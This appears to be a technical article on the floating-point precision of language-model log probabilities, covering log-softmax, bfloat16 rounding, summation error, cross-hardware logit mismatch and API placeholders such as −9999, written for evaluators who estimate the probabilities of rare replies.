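Terms that underflow can still matter, because the largest terms in a sum may underflow along with the rest, as they do here. *Computing the Cumulative Distribution Function and Quantiles of the One-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Statistic* (2018) describes a sum from classical statistics in which, for large samples, the most important terms probably all contain a factor that underflows. Leaving them out makes the answer wrong by orders of magnitude. With the shift, only terms that are negligible next to the largest one can underflow.

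The result is at least the largest x_i and at most ln n above it, where n is the number of terms. Summing the probabilities of a million wordings therefore gives a log probability at most about 13.8 nats above that of the most likely wording, which is a useful check on a program's output.

For two terms with x at least as large as y, the formula becomes

ln(e^x + e^y) = x + log1p(e^(y − x))

where log1p(s) is a library function that computes ln(1 + s) without first rounding 1 + s. In double precision, 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1, whose logarithm is zero, while log1p(10⁻¹⁷) correctly returns 10⁻¹⁷. A program can use the two-term form to add new terms to a running total as they arrive. *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models* (2010) describes this as generally more accurate than one shift for the whole list, but slower. If x and y are both minus infinity, y −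 x is NaN, so the code has to treat that case separately.

The benefit of log1p depends on the size of the result. When x is −999, adding a correction smaller than about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ has no effect in double precision, whichever function computed the correction. When the result is close to zero, log1p can preserve a small correction. In log-softmax, the result is close to zero when one token is nearly certain. The sum of exponentials is then 1 plus a tiny amount, and the ordinary formula rounds the sum to 1 and gives the token a log probability of exactly zero.

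*Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) works out when this happens. If a format has b significant bits, counting the leading 1, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2^(1−b), and anything smaller than half that gap is lost to rounding when added to 1. The likely token's log probability therefore becomes zero when its logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of all the others by more than b ln 2. The threshold is 5.5 nats in bfloat16, 16.6 in single precision and 36.7 in double, which matches what Barron and colleagues found.

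When a completion's probability is computed in single precision, the rounding error is trivial, at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token. In bfloat16, the errors add up over a long reply. A token with probability 0.997 has a log probability of −0.003, but the ordinary formula gives zero. Over a thousand such tokens, the computed probability of the reply is 20 times too high.

The loss also matters in single precision when the evaluator wants the probability of every token except the likely one. Barron and colleagues use the logits 9, −9 and −9. Suppose the first belongs to a token that begins a refusal. The ordinary formula gives that token a log probability of 0, so subtracting its probability from 1 gives 0 for the other two tokens combined. Their true combined probability is about 3 in a hundred million. Taking the log-sum-exp of their two logits and subtracting the log-sum-exp of all three gives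 the correct log probability, −17.3.

Barron and colleagues repair log-softmax by leaving the largest term out of the sum and using log1p to add it back. Maaz found that if all the other logits are minus infinity, taking the logarithm of the remaining sum before adding the largest term back gives correct probabilities but NaN gradients, which should measure how the result responds to small changes in the logits. Applying log1p directly to the remaining sum avoids the NaNs.

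### Does the shift itself cause errors?

Subtracting a large number and adding it back later can ruin a calculation, so it is reasonable to ask whether the shift does any harm. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, answered this by following the rounding errors through each step. They assumed that every basic operation has a relative error of at most u, which is half of machine epsilon. Without the shift, and if nothing overflows or underflows, the computed value of y = ln Σ e^(x_i) is off by at most about

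(|y| + n + 1) u

The bound for the shifted version has an extra part that grows with the distance between the largest and smallest x_i. However, a term far below the largest has a tiny exponential, so its error barely affects the sum. They concluded that the shift has little effect on accuracy.

They also tested both formulas on 2,500 sets of ten values taken from a network that recognises handwritten digits. In simulated half precision, the unshifted formula overflowed on 475 sets, while the shifted formula never overflowed. The two formulas had identical errors on 92 percent of the remaining sets.

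Language models have far more than ten logits per step. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the factor of n in the bound allows an error of 0.006 nats per token in single precision. Blanchard and colleagues call this factor pessimistic because rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. They expect it to be closer to a small multiple of the square root of n, which would make the error about 0.00002 nats. In half precision, the worst-case bound is too loose to be useful beyond about 2,000 terms, which is a good reason to compute the log-softmax in single precision even if the rest of the model runs in 16 bits. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) does this. It runs the body of its model in bfloat16, computes the final logits and the log-softmax in single precision, and uses double precision for verification.

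### The price in digits

If the stored value of ln p is off by δ, the probability it represents is off by a factor of e^δ. For small δ this factor is about 1 + δ, so an absolute error in the logarithm becomes a relative error of about the same size in the probability. An error of 0.01 in ln p makes p wrong by about 1 percent, whether ln p is −5 or −5,000.

Floating point keeps the relative error of a stored number roughly constant, so the absolute error grows with the number's size. Between 512 and 1,024, the gap between neighbouring values is 512 times machine epsilon. The same gap applies to a log probability near −700, whether it belongs to an unlikely short reply or an ordinary long one.

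| Format | Gap between stored values near −700 (nats) | The same gap as a factor on p | Largest error from one rounding, as a factor on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 + 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 + 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Single precision | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00006 | 1.00003 |
| Half precision | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| bfloat16 | 4 | 55 | 7.4 |

In bfloat16, the values on either side of −700 are −704 and −696. Replies with log probabilities of −701.9 and −698.1 therefore both round to −700, although the second is 45 times more probable. Eight-bit formats are even less precise. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) mentions that companies often run models in FP8, one version of which stores only 3 significand bits. Near −100, its neighbouring values are 8 nats apart, which is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

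Coarse spacing also affects logits. Pythia-70M's logits are around 1,061, where bfloat16 values are 8 apart, but its top two logits typically differ by 0.73. Running the model in bfloat16 raised its average negative log probability per token from 4.55 to 6.68 nats, so a typical token got about an eighth of the probability it should have.

No later step can recover digits that rounding has already removed. Yang, Tang and colleagues passed already rounded log probabilities to PyTorch's divergence function. In 40 to 99 percent of their test batches, depending on the settings, even an exact calculation from those inputs differed by 1 percent or more from the value implied by the original logits. Many of the batches compared nearly identical distributions, where small errors matter most. An evaluator who compares a model with a slightly retrained copy faces a similar problem, and should keep the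 logits or save the log probabilities in at least single precision.

Xu and colleagues argue that logarithms waste precision even in 64 bits. They found that, within double precision's normal range, calculations on logarithms were less accurate than calculations on the probabilities themselves, and became worse as the probabilities got smaller. In their example, the logarithms −402.1 and −408.1 have the same floating-point exponent, but the probabilities they represent are about 2⁻⁵⁸¹ and 2⁻⁵⁸⁹. The logarithm's significand therefore has to store the size of the probability as well as its digits, while most of the exponent bits go unused. Near −700, the logarithm loses about nine bits of precision this way, making it 500 to 1,000 times coarser than the probability stored directly as a double.

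They are right about this, but an error of one part in 10¹³ is of no consequence to a safety evaluation.

### Adding up thousands of terms

Each addition to the running total can introduce a rounding error, and the errors get larger as the total moves away from zero. For a thousand tokens at one nat each, single-precision rounding errors can total at most about 0.03 nats, or 3 percent of the probability. If the errors are random in direction, the total is probably around 0.0004 nats. For 10,000 tokens, the worst case is 3 nats, which changes the probability by a factor of 20, and the typical error is around 0.015 nats.

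Rounding errors can all go in the same direction. When the total is near −700 in single precision, adding a log probability smaller than 0.00003 in magnitude leaves it unchanged, so tokens with a probability above 0.99997 have no effect on it. The error from one such token is negligible, but a long stretch of memorised text can contain thousands of them, and every error makes the reply look more probable than it is.

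In bfloat16, a running total can stop changing. If every token has a log probability of −1, the total is exact down to −256. The next value the format can hold is −258, so −257 is halfway between the two and rounds to −256 under the usual rule. A thousand-token reply then scores −256 instead of −1,000, which overstates its probability by a factor of about 10³²³. Library functions that sum a list often keep the total in a higher-precision format, but a loop that adds one bfloat16 number at a time may not.

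The simplest way to reduce rounding error in the sum is to convert each log probability to double precision before adding it. Even for 10,000 tokens, the additions then contribute an error of less than one part in a hundred million. This takes negligible computation compared with running the model.

Where double precision is unavailable or slow, compensated summation gets most of the benefit. The program keeps a second variable, c, which starts at zero and holds whatever rounding removed from the last addition. To add x to the total s, it computes

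y = x − c, t = s + y, c = (t − s) − y

and then replaces s with t. Suppose the total is −700 in single precision and the next few tokens each contribute −0.00001. The first three leave the total unchanged, but c keeps track of them, and at the fourth the accumulated amount is large enough to move it. The final error is then about the same as that of storing the answer once, regardless of how many terms there are. In Python, `math.fsum` uses a related method to add doubles with only a single rounding at the end.

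A compiler can undo compensated summation. The correction, (t − s) − y, is always zero in ordinary algebra, and the `-ffast-math` option allows the compiler to remove it on that basis.

### Converting back to a probability

A program may handle logarithms correctly and then call `exp` on the last line to print a probability. In double precision, `exp` returns zero for any input below about −745.1, so the program prints zero for a reply with a log probability of −1,000 nats.

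The same mistake can happen in the middle of a program. *Fast Exact Bayesian Inference for Sparse Signals in the Normal Sequence Model* (2018) describes a statistical algorithm that started to fail at sample sizes of about 500 because its coefficients went out of range. Switching to logarithms fixed this, provided the program never exponentiates an intermediate result. Multiplication becomes addition, division becomes subtraction, and addition becomes log-sum-exp, which can exponentiate safely because it shifts the logarithms first.

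The ratio of two completion probabilities is often large enough to represent even when the probabilities are not. To find how much more likely one reply is than another, the program should subtract their log probabilities and then exponentiate the difference. For replies with log probabilities of −999 and −1,000, this gives 2.72, whereas exponentiating first gives zero divided by zero.

For the completion probability itself, the safest thing to print is the logarithm, together with its base and the number of tokens. Readers who prefer powers of ten can have those too:

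1. Divide ln p by 2.302585 to get log10 p. For −1,000 this is −434.294.
2. Round down to a whole number, −435, which is the power of ten.
3. Subtract it from log10 p, leaving 0.706, and raise 10 to that power, which gives 5.1.

The program can then print "5.1e-435" as text, but converting that text back into a floating-point number would give zero.

The number of digits reported for p should match the precision of the format that stored its logarithm. When the logarithm is near −1,000, single precision gives about four reliable digits of p, provided the logits were that accurate. In bfloat16, neighbouring logarithms in that range correspond to probabilities about 1.7 powers of ten apart, so neither the exponent nor the leading digits of 5.1 × 10^−435 are reliable.

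### Other ways to hold very small numbers

Rescaling the probabilities can also prevent underflow. Researchers often do this with hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of observations as generated by a sequence of unseen states. The probability of the observations so far shrinks at every step, and the textbook author Christopher Bishop warned that it can fall below double precision's range after about 100 steps. *Hidden Markov Models with Momentum* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to multiply by a scaling factor c_t at each step t to bring the numbers back to a convenient size, then recover the final log probability as −Σ ln c_t.

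To compute the probability of a language model's reply, a program could multiply the running product by 2⁵⁰⁰ whenever it fell below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and count how often it did so. Multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent, so this step adds no rounding error. The method is fast and, in double precision, slightly more accurate than adding logarithms. But it needs each token's probability rather than its logarithm, and a single-precision softmax may already have rounded that probability to zero. *libhmm* (2026), which describes a software library for hidden Markov models, gives a similar reason for using logarithms throughout: rescaling can fail silently if a number underflows before the program rescales it.

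A program can also store the exponent separately, as an integer with a much larger range. Eric Ristad and Peter Yianilos's *Library of Practical Abstractions*, from the 1990s, included a number type that combined a single-precision significand with a 32-bit exponent. On the machines of the time, this type was 10 to 20 times slower than ordinary double precision, while logarithms were 13 to 60 times slower. Ristad and Yianilos called logarithms the most accurate of their options, but they were comparing double-precision logarithms with single-precision significands, so this doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues. A separate exponent with a double-precision significand gives both range and accuracy, and is a reasonable choice for someone willing to write the extra code.

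Arbitrary-precision software lets the user choose the number of digits and has an enormous exponent range. Xu and colleagues used one such library, MPFR, set to 256 bits, to compute the correct answers for their tests. MPFR is too slow to run inside a language model, but it can multiply a few thousand token probabilities very quickly, so it is a good independent check on a program that uses logarithms.

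Xu and colleagues propose using posits, a number format that doesn't fix how many bits go to the exponent. Numbers near 1 use fewer exponent bits than extremely large or small numbers, which leaves more bits for precision. They tested posits on a genetics program that calculates probabilities as small as 2^(−2.9 million) over 500,000 steps. With 64-bit posits, every result had a relative error below 10⁻⁸. With logarithms in double precision, only 2.4 percent of the results were that accurate. Their posit circuits were also up to a third faster than the logarithm circuits, mainly because log-sum-exp is slow. On their test chip, adding two numbers stored as logarithms took 64 clock cycles, compared with 6 for ordinary doubles and 8 for posits.

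Posits can still run out of range. On 222,131 probabilities from a program that looks for genetic variants, one version of the format underflowed 132 times and another twice. The version with the widest range never underflowed, but it was the least accurate of the three on the less extreme values. All three versions have far larger exponents than the standard posit. *Beating Posits at Their Own Game* (Hunhold, 2024) gives the smallest positive number in a standard 64-bit posit as about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁵. A product of token probabilities of 0.5 would reach that limit after 248 tokens, while double precision could handle more than four times as many.

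The other obstacle to using posits is hardware. They are too slow in software, so Xu and colleagues ran their tests on reconfigurable chips. In *The Accuracy and Efficiency of Posit Arithmetic* (2021), Ciocirlan, Loghin and colleagues built a 32-bit posit unit into a processor. It needed 30 percent more chip resources than the ordinary floating-point unit and sped up a set of scientific benchmarks by at most 2 percent.

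Posits are most useful for long calculations that add and multiply at every step. After the log-softmax, scoring a reply only requires multiplying probabilities, so it avoids the additions that are slow in log space. For a reply of a thousand tokens, rounding when adding logarithms in double precision typically changes the probability by about one part in a trillion, far less than the error in most models' logits.

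## How exact the model's own scores are

Working with logarithms cannot correct a logit that is already wrong. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, one bfloat16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. When the same model answered the same question in bfloat16 under different system settings, "know" had 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know".

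Bfloat16 can only store numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, and a change of one step in one logit is enough to explain this difference. If the logit of "know" falls by one step and the other logits stay the same, the softmax gives almost exactly the other run's probabilities. The log probability of "know" changes by 0.065 nats, which changes its probability by about 6 percent. This change in log probability is thousands of times the error that log-softmax typically adds in single precision.

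### Where the errors come from

A language model computes its logits by passing numbers through dozens of layers, most of which multiply them by large matrices of weights, the values learned in training. Developers usually release these weights in 16 bits. This rounding doesn't make an evaluation of the released model less accurate, because that model is defined by the rounded weights. However, the software also rounds intermediate results to 16 bits between operations, which does introduce error, and each layer works from the rounded results of the layer before.

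The rounding error in a sum depends on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. In single precision both orders give the same answer. A GPU adds thousands of products for each output of a matrix multiplication and works on many at once, so the order depends on the chip and the program.

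Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, compared an NVIDIA GPU with an AMD one. When both ran the same matrix multiplication, more than 90% of the outputs differed, even with a program that fixed the order in which the GPU combined blocks of the sum. Adding the products one at a time gave identical results on both. The difference therefore arises inside the chips' built-in matrix instructions, which ordinary software settings do not control.

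A prompt's logits can also depend on which other prompts the GPU is processing. Servers handle several requests together in a batch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that changing the batch size can make the software divide the work differently, which changes the order of the additions. It is less clear whether large or small batches cause more variation. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran exam questions 50 times each alongside other questions, and found that token probabilities varied more as the batch grew from 2 to 16. Yuan and colleagues found more variation at a batch size of 8 than at 32, but they were measuring variation across different numbers of GPUs.

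Two programs can also compute different scores from the same weights. vLLM, a widely used program for generating text quickly, and Transformers, Hugging Face's general-purpose library, use different code for the same mathematical steps. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points to one reason for disagreement, which is that when one operation feeds into another, a program can either round the intermediate result to bfloat16 or keep it in single precision. Some fast programs also save memory by storing what they have computed for earlier tokens in fewer bits.

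A small error can have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts that score highest. If rounding changes which experts score highest, the token passes through different weights. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one such model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, in both vLLM and Transformers. The two programs picked the same experts in every layer at only 8 percent of the text positions checked. On average, they picked different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers.

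### The error in one token's log probability

Most of this research comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own replies. Fast software such as vLLM generates the replies, and separate training software recomputes their probabilities. The difference between the two programs' probabilities is called training–inference mismatch. It can ruin a training run, so researchers have worked out how an error in the logits affects a token's log probability.

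Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, assume that every logit is off by at most some small amount ε. The log probability of token a is z_a − ln Σ_j e^(z_j). Raising z_a by a little raises the first term by the same amount, but it also raises the log-sum-exp by p_a times that amount. The net effect is 1 − p_a times the change. Raising the logit of another token k lowers the log probability of a by p_k times the change. If ε_k is the error in logit k, the error in ln p_a is therefore about

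(1 − p_a) ε_a − Σ_(k≠a) p_k ε_k

The worst case is for token a's logit to be off by ε in one direction and all the others by ε in the opposite direction. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_a, so each part contributes ε(1 − p_a), and the error is at most

2ε(1 − p_a)

In the Australian example, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.657 and "Sydney" 0.012. If each logit can be off by up to 0.05, the log probability of "Canberra" can be off by up to 0.034 nats and that of "Sydney" by up to 0.099. The maximum error is 0.0003 nats for a token with a probability of 0.997 and 0.1 nats for a one-in-a-billion token. It approaches zero for near-certain tokens and grows as tokens get rarer, but it never exceeds twice the maximum logit error.

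Rare tokens seldom reach this worst case. If the logit errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the formula gives a standard deviation between σ and 1.4σ for the error in a rare token's log probability. The upper end applies when one other token, such as the first word of a refusal, is almost certain.

Yu and colleagues reach much the same result through the odds of a token, p/(1 − p). Let p be the token's probability in one program, q its probability in the other, and d the difference between the logarithms of the two odds. By definition,

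(1 − q)/q = e^d (1 − p)/p

Adding 1 to both sides and multiplying by p gives

p/q = p + (1 − p) e^d

This expression is exact for errors of any size. For small d, its logarithm is about (1 − p)d. If no logit is off by more than ε, d is at most 2ε, which gives Li and colleagues' bound. Their bound is exact only in the limit of small errors. With p = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.02 nats, while the exact worst case is 0.062. For errors of 0.1 or less, the difference is unimportant.

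The log-odds form is useful because d hardly depends on how likely the token is. In Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of d varied by less than a factor of two between tokens predicted with low confidence and tokens given a probability near 1. Over the same range, the typical error in ln p varied by a factor of about 320,000, and nearly all of that variation came from the multiplier 1 − p.

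Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, expect much larger relative errors for rare tokens. They assume that the error in a token's probability p has a variance proportional to p(1 − p). For rare tokens, the relative error then grows as 1/√p, so a one-in-a-million token would have 100 times the relative error of a one-in-a-hundred token. Under the log-odds account, both tokens would have about the same relative error.

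The measurements favour the log-odds account. Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, even when it was close to zero. Zhao and colleagues' data show unusually large gaps where the sampler draws a rare token at an otherwise predictable point. The log-odds account also predicts this, because 1 − p is nearly 0 for the expected token and nearly 1 for the rare one. Not all of the disagreement in their data is numerical, though, because the weights could change partway through a reply during the training runs. Fu and colleagues looked only at the ten most likely tokens at each step, and Yu and colleagues at the top 256, but a dangerous token might rank far lower.

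Fu and colleagues conclude that these variations are negligible when a probability is close to 0 or 1. This is right for predicting which words the model will produce, but misleading for rare events. A one-in-a-million token could double in probability without a visible change on their scale, so an evaluator of rare outputs needs the relative error.

### Rare tokens that the software itself samples

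Li and colleagues also argue that when inference software samples a rare token, it has usually overstated that token's probability. Noise raises some rare tokens' logits and lowers others, and the software is more likely to sample the tokens whose logits were raised.

To estimate the size of the effect, they assume independent, normally distributed logit errors with standard deviation σ. Once the software has drawn token a, the most probable errors are about σ²(1 − p_a) in that token's logit and −σ²p_k in the logit of each other token k. For a rare token, this makes the log probability too high by σ² to 2σ². With the noise that Yu and colleagues measured, the error is about 1 percent of the probability in a conventional model and 12 to 25 percent in a mixture-of-experts model.

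Averaged over everything a program samples, the log probability it gives its own tokens exceeds the one another program gives them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative, so the direction of the average bias is certain. The effect on rare tokens is less well established. Li and colleagues cite earlier measurements that found it, but Yu and colleagues' data don't show it clearly. In their mixture-of-experts model, the median of d stayed within 0.006 of zero at every level of confidence, while Li and colleagues' formula would predict a shift of at least 0.05 for the less likely tokens. The comparison is rough, because the real errors are not normally distributed and even the least confident group had a typical probability of about a third, which is far from rare.

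This bias doesn't arise if a person wrote the harmful reply in advance, because the software didn't choose the tokens and so couldn't favor those whose errors happened to raise their probabilities. It does arise if a safety evaluator samples replies with vLLM and keeps the log probabilities vLLM reports, and it carries over into any importance weights calculated from them. Scoring the sampled replies again with different software removes most of the bias.

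### How large the gaps are

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared bfloat16 with half precision on the same GPU. The table shows their result for one small model beside those of Fuadi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, who used bfloat16 on both sides of their comparisons. OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE are mixture-of-experts models. The others are dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights.

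| Model | What differed | Typical logit error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | bfloat16 and half precision | 0.026 | Du and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NVIDIA and AMD | 0.073 | Fuadi and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | vLLM and Transformers | 0.079 | Yu and colleagues |
| OLMoE | NVIDIA and AMD | 0.15 | Fuadi and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | vLLM and Transformers | 0.34 | Yu and colleagues |
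| Jais 8B | NVIDIA and AMD | 0.54 | Fuadi and colleagues |

These are root-mean-square differences. Fuadi and colleagues' figures may overstate the problem somewhat because they include any shift shared by all the logits, which doesn't affect probabilities.

Errors are especially large in mixture-of-experts models. In the dense Qwen model, 0.003 percent of the logits differed between the two programs by more than 0.5, and none by more than 1. In the mixture-of-experts model, nearly 10 percent differed by more than 0.5, and the largest difference was 10.5. Errors were larger where the programs had chosen different experts. Even where all the choices matched, the typical error was three times that of the dense model, possibly because their choices had differed earlier in the text. Among 12 million sampled tokens, the largest value of d was 19.4, which would change a rare token's probability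 by a factor of about 260 million.

The zero-mismatch paper compared the log probabilities that vLLM and the training software gave to tokens while training Qwen3-1.7B, a small dense model. The average gap was small, but the largest gap in a typical batch was close to 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability. In another example, using Qwen3-8B in bfloat16, both programs gave nearly the same log probability to most tokens in the sentence "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At "that", the training software instead gave the highest probability, 56 percent, to a colon and a line break. For the two programs to have different top tokens there, the difference between the two options' log probabilities must have changed by at least 0.25 nats from one program to the other.

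Greedy replies diverge even when the logit errors are small, because one near-tie between tokens is enough. In Du and colleagues' tests, switching between bfloat16 and half precision changed 49 to 100 percent of replies, depending on the model and task. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 mathematics answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, though the total score only moved from 27 to 28. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, over 90 percent of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent in single precision.

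A user's post on the vLLM forum, *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, reports a similar gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in bfloat16. The log probabilities from vLLM and Transformers differed by 5 percent on average and by 38 percent at most. This is an anecdote based on two prompts, and the percentages are hard to interpret because a 38 percent difference is trivial for log probabilities near −0.0001 and enormous for those near −20. For the token " not", the two programs gave probabilities of 0.51 and 0.55. The user reported a relative difference below 1 percent in single precision.

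None of these studies measured the probability of harmful text. They mostly used mathematics problems and exam questions, and the reinforcement learning papers mainly looked at tokens the model had sampled, most of which are fairly likely. The size of the logit errors and the formulas for how they affect log probabilities should still apply to safety evaluations, since both depend more on the model and software than on the subject of the text. The remedies often don't apply. For example, Li and colleagues keep training stable by excluding any token less than about 2.3 millionths as likely as the most likely token, but an evaluator of rare outputs may need those tokens.

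### From one token to a whole reply

Suppose every token's log probability is 0.01 nats too high. Over a 500-token reply, the errors add up to 5 nats, so the computed probability of the reply is e⁵, or about 148, times the true value. If the errors are the same size but independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel. The total error is then typically about 0.01 × √500 = 0.22 nats, which changes the probability by a factor of e^0.22, or about 1.25.

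A systematic error of this size is realistic. Fuadi and colleagues measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0071 nats per token between the NVIDIA and AMD runs for Jais, so the log probability of text sampled on the NVIDIA GPU would be lower by that amount per token on the AMD one, on average. If this held for 500 tokens, the two completion probabilities would typically differ by a factor of about 34. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was 0.0002 nats per token, and the same calculation gives a difference of 12 percent. Pythia-70M's loss of about 2 nats per token in bfloat16 is far larger than either divergence.

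The error in a harmful reply's score may be concentrated in a few tokens. A model that normally refuses might give the first words of a compliant answer very low probabilities and the rest high ones. Take a 500-token reply with five very rare tokens and 495 tokens of probability 0.9, scored by a model with the dense Qwen model's logit noise. By the formula above, the five rare tokens together contribute an error of about 0.2 nats, and the other 495 contribute about the same. If the errors are independent, the combined error is about 0.3 nats (a factor of 1.4), or about 1.3 nats (a factor of nearly 4) with the mixture-of-experts model's noise.

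*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared the log probabilities that inference and training software gave to whole replies. In bfloat16, the gap between them grew with the length of the reply. It was about 24 times smaller in half precision, which has finer spacing between numbers. But Fuadi and colleagues could not use half precision for Jais, because one of that model's intermediate values reaches about 120,000 and the format overflows above 65,504.

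### What an evaluator can do

The best check is to score the reply again with the whole model running in single precision. Every bfloat16 weight converts to single precision without rounding, so this is still the same model. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, keeps the weights in 16 bits and converts each one just before using it, which takes 34 percent less memory than running everything in single precision. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged between set-ups.

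The extra running time is usually acceptable because scoring a fixed reply takes only one pass through the model. An evaluator can score hundreds of replies this way even when generating them in single precision would be too slow. Fuadi and colleagues' version of the method took 1.24 times as long as bfloat16 on OLMoE and 3.15 times as long on Jais. Leaving the feed-forward layers in bfloat16 reduced the Jais figure to 1.3 and kept 94 percent of the reduction in squared logit error.

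Both runs in a comparison need the higher precision. When Fuadi and colleagues ran OLMoE in single precision on the AMD GPU only, its logits moved further from the bfloat16 logits on the NVIDIA GPU. With single precision on both GPUs, 98.4 percent of the replies were identical, up from about a third.

Running only the final layer in single precision takes less compute but helps less. Du and colleagues did this at steps where the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other. The share of TinyLlama's mathematics answers that matched between bfloat16 and half precision rose from 41 to 63 percent, but the gain disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above. Fuadi and colleagues computed the final layer in single precision, rounded the results back to bfloat16, and got exactly the same logits as before.

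These findings are compatible. In about half of Du and colleagues' diverging answers, bfloat16 had rounded the top two logits to the same number, and single precision could separate them again. Fuadi and colleagues' last step reintroduced that rounding. An evaluator should therefore keep the final logits in single precision, which avoids a rounding error of up to 0.06 on logits between 16 and 32. This does not remove errors from earlier layers.

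An evaluator may learn nothing from repeating the same run. Du and colleagues got identical results every time they repeated a run in the same format, even though the two formats disagreed on most prompts. Varying the batch size and the other prompts in the batch is more informative, as is varying the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the software if possible. For each variation, the evaluator should record the average signed difference per token from the single-precision result. If this average stays away from zero, the total error will grow in proportion to the length of the reply.

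The report should then give both the estimate and its spread, for example "ln p = −701.3 in single precision, and −702.4 to −700.1 across twelve bfloat16 set-ups", and name the software versions. If the deployed model runs in bfloat16, the bfloat16 probabilities are the ones that apply to its users, and the single-precision figure is mainly a check on them. To combine several set-ups into one figure for users, the evaluator should use log-sum-exp to average the probabilities, rather than average the log probabilities. For log probabilities of −700, −701 and −702, the log of the average probability is −700.7, while the average of the log probabilities is −701.

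Evaluators who can only reach a model through a company's online service can't choose the precision or the batch size. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that when GPT-4.1 was sent the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, the log probability of a given token kept fluctuating around its average. The paper treats each value as a draw from a distribution, and an evaluator can do the same by repeating the request on different days and reporting the mean and the range. This measures only the errors that vary, not any error that all of the company's servers share.

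## What model software returns in place of a small probability

Rounding usually changes a token's log probability by a fraction of a nat. A much larger error can occur when the server running the model has no log probability to send for a token, or sends a number that can be mistaken for one. One such number can change a reply's total log probability by thousands of nats.

### Limits and defaults

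Servers often report only the few most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's chat interface reported at most 20 per position on 4 October 2026, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. The limit was 5 in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). The vLLM column below combines vLLM's command-line options from May 2026, user guide from September and sampling code from November.

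| | OpenAI | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities sent by default | None | None |
| Most likely tokens per position | Up to 20 | Up to 20, unless the operator raises the limit |
| Whole vocabulary | Not offered | `logprobs=-1`, with a raised limit |
| Particular tokens the evaluator names | Not offered | `logprob_token_ids` |
| Generated token that is outside the top 20 | −9999.0 | Its own log probability |
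| Before or after temperature and filtering | Not documented | Before, unless the operator changes `--logprobs-mode` |

Some parts of a reply come without a log probability. OpenAI's sample response, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", has nine log probabilities, one for each word and punctuation mark, but none for the end marker. The nine add up to −0.407, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. This is the probability that a reply begins with those words. The completion probability also includes the end marker, so it can't be higher.

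Reasoning models also generate hidden tokens before the reply, and OpenAI returns log probabilities only for the reply. Their sum is the log probability of the reply given the reasoning that the model wrote, and different reasoning could have made the same reply far more or less likely. The sample request turns reasoning off. OpenAI puts the tokens of a refusal in a separate list, and the main list can then be null. A program that treats null as an empty list and sums it gets 0, which is the log probability of an event that is certain to happen.

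### Minus 9999

In March 2025, users of OpenAI's forum asked why some tokens had a log probability of −9999. In the thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, one contributor posted the log probabilities of the first 20 tokens of a poem. The twentieth token, "are", was not among the 20 most likely tokens at that position, so the server returned −9999 for it.

OpenAI now documents a log probability of −9999 as a sign that the token is "very unlikely". That is misleading here because "are" could have been almost as probable as "echo", the last of the 20 listed tokens. The log probability of "echo" was −5.769, which is a probability of 0.3 percent. Taken literally, −9999 would mean a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³.

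The total for the 20 tokens depends almost entirely on what the program does with "are":

| Treatment of "are" | Total (nats) |
|---|---|
| Add −9999 | −10,020.05 |
| Skip it | −21.05 |
| Use the highest value it could have, −5.77 | −26.82 |

The placeholder far outweighs the other nineteen terms in the sum. It also makes rankings unreliable, because a reply with one placeholder will nearly always rank above a reply with two, whatever else they contain. If the program then converts the total to a probability, `exp` returns zero, so the reply appears impossible when a value is only missing.

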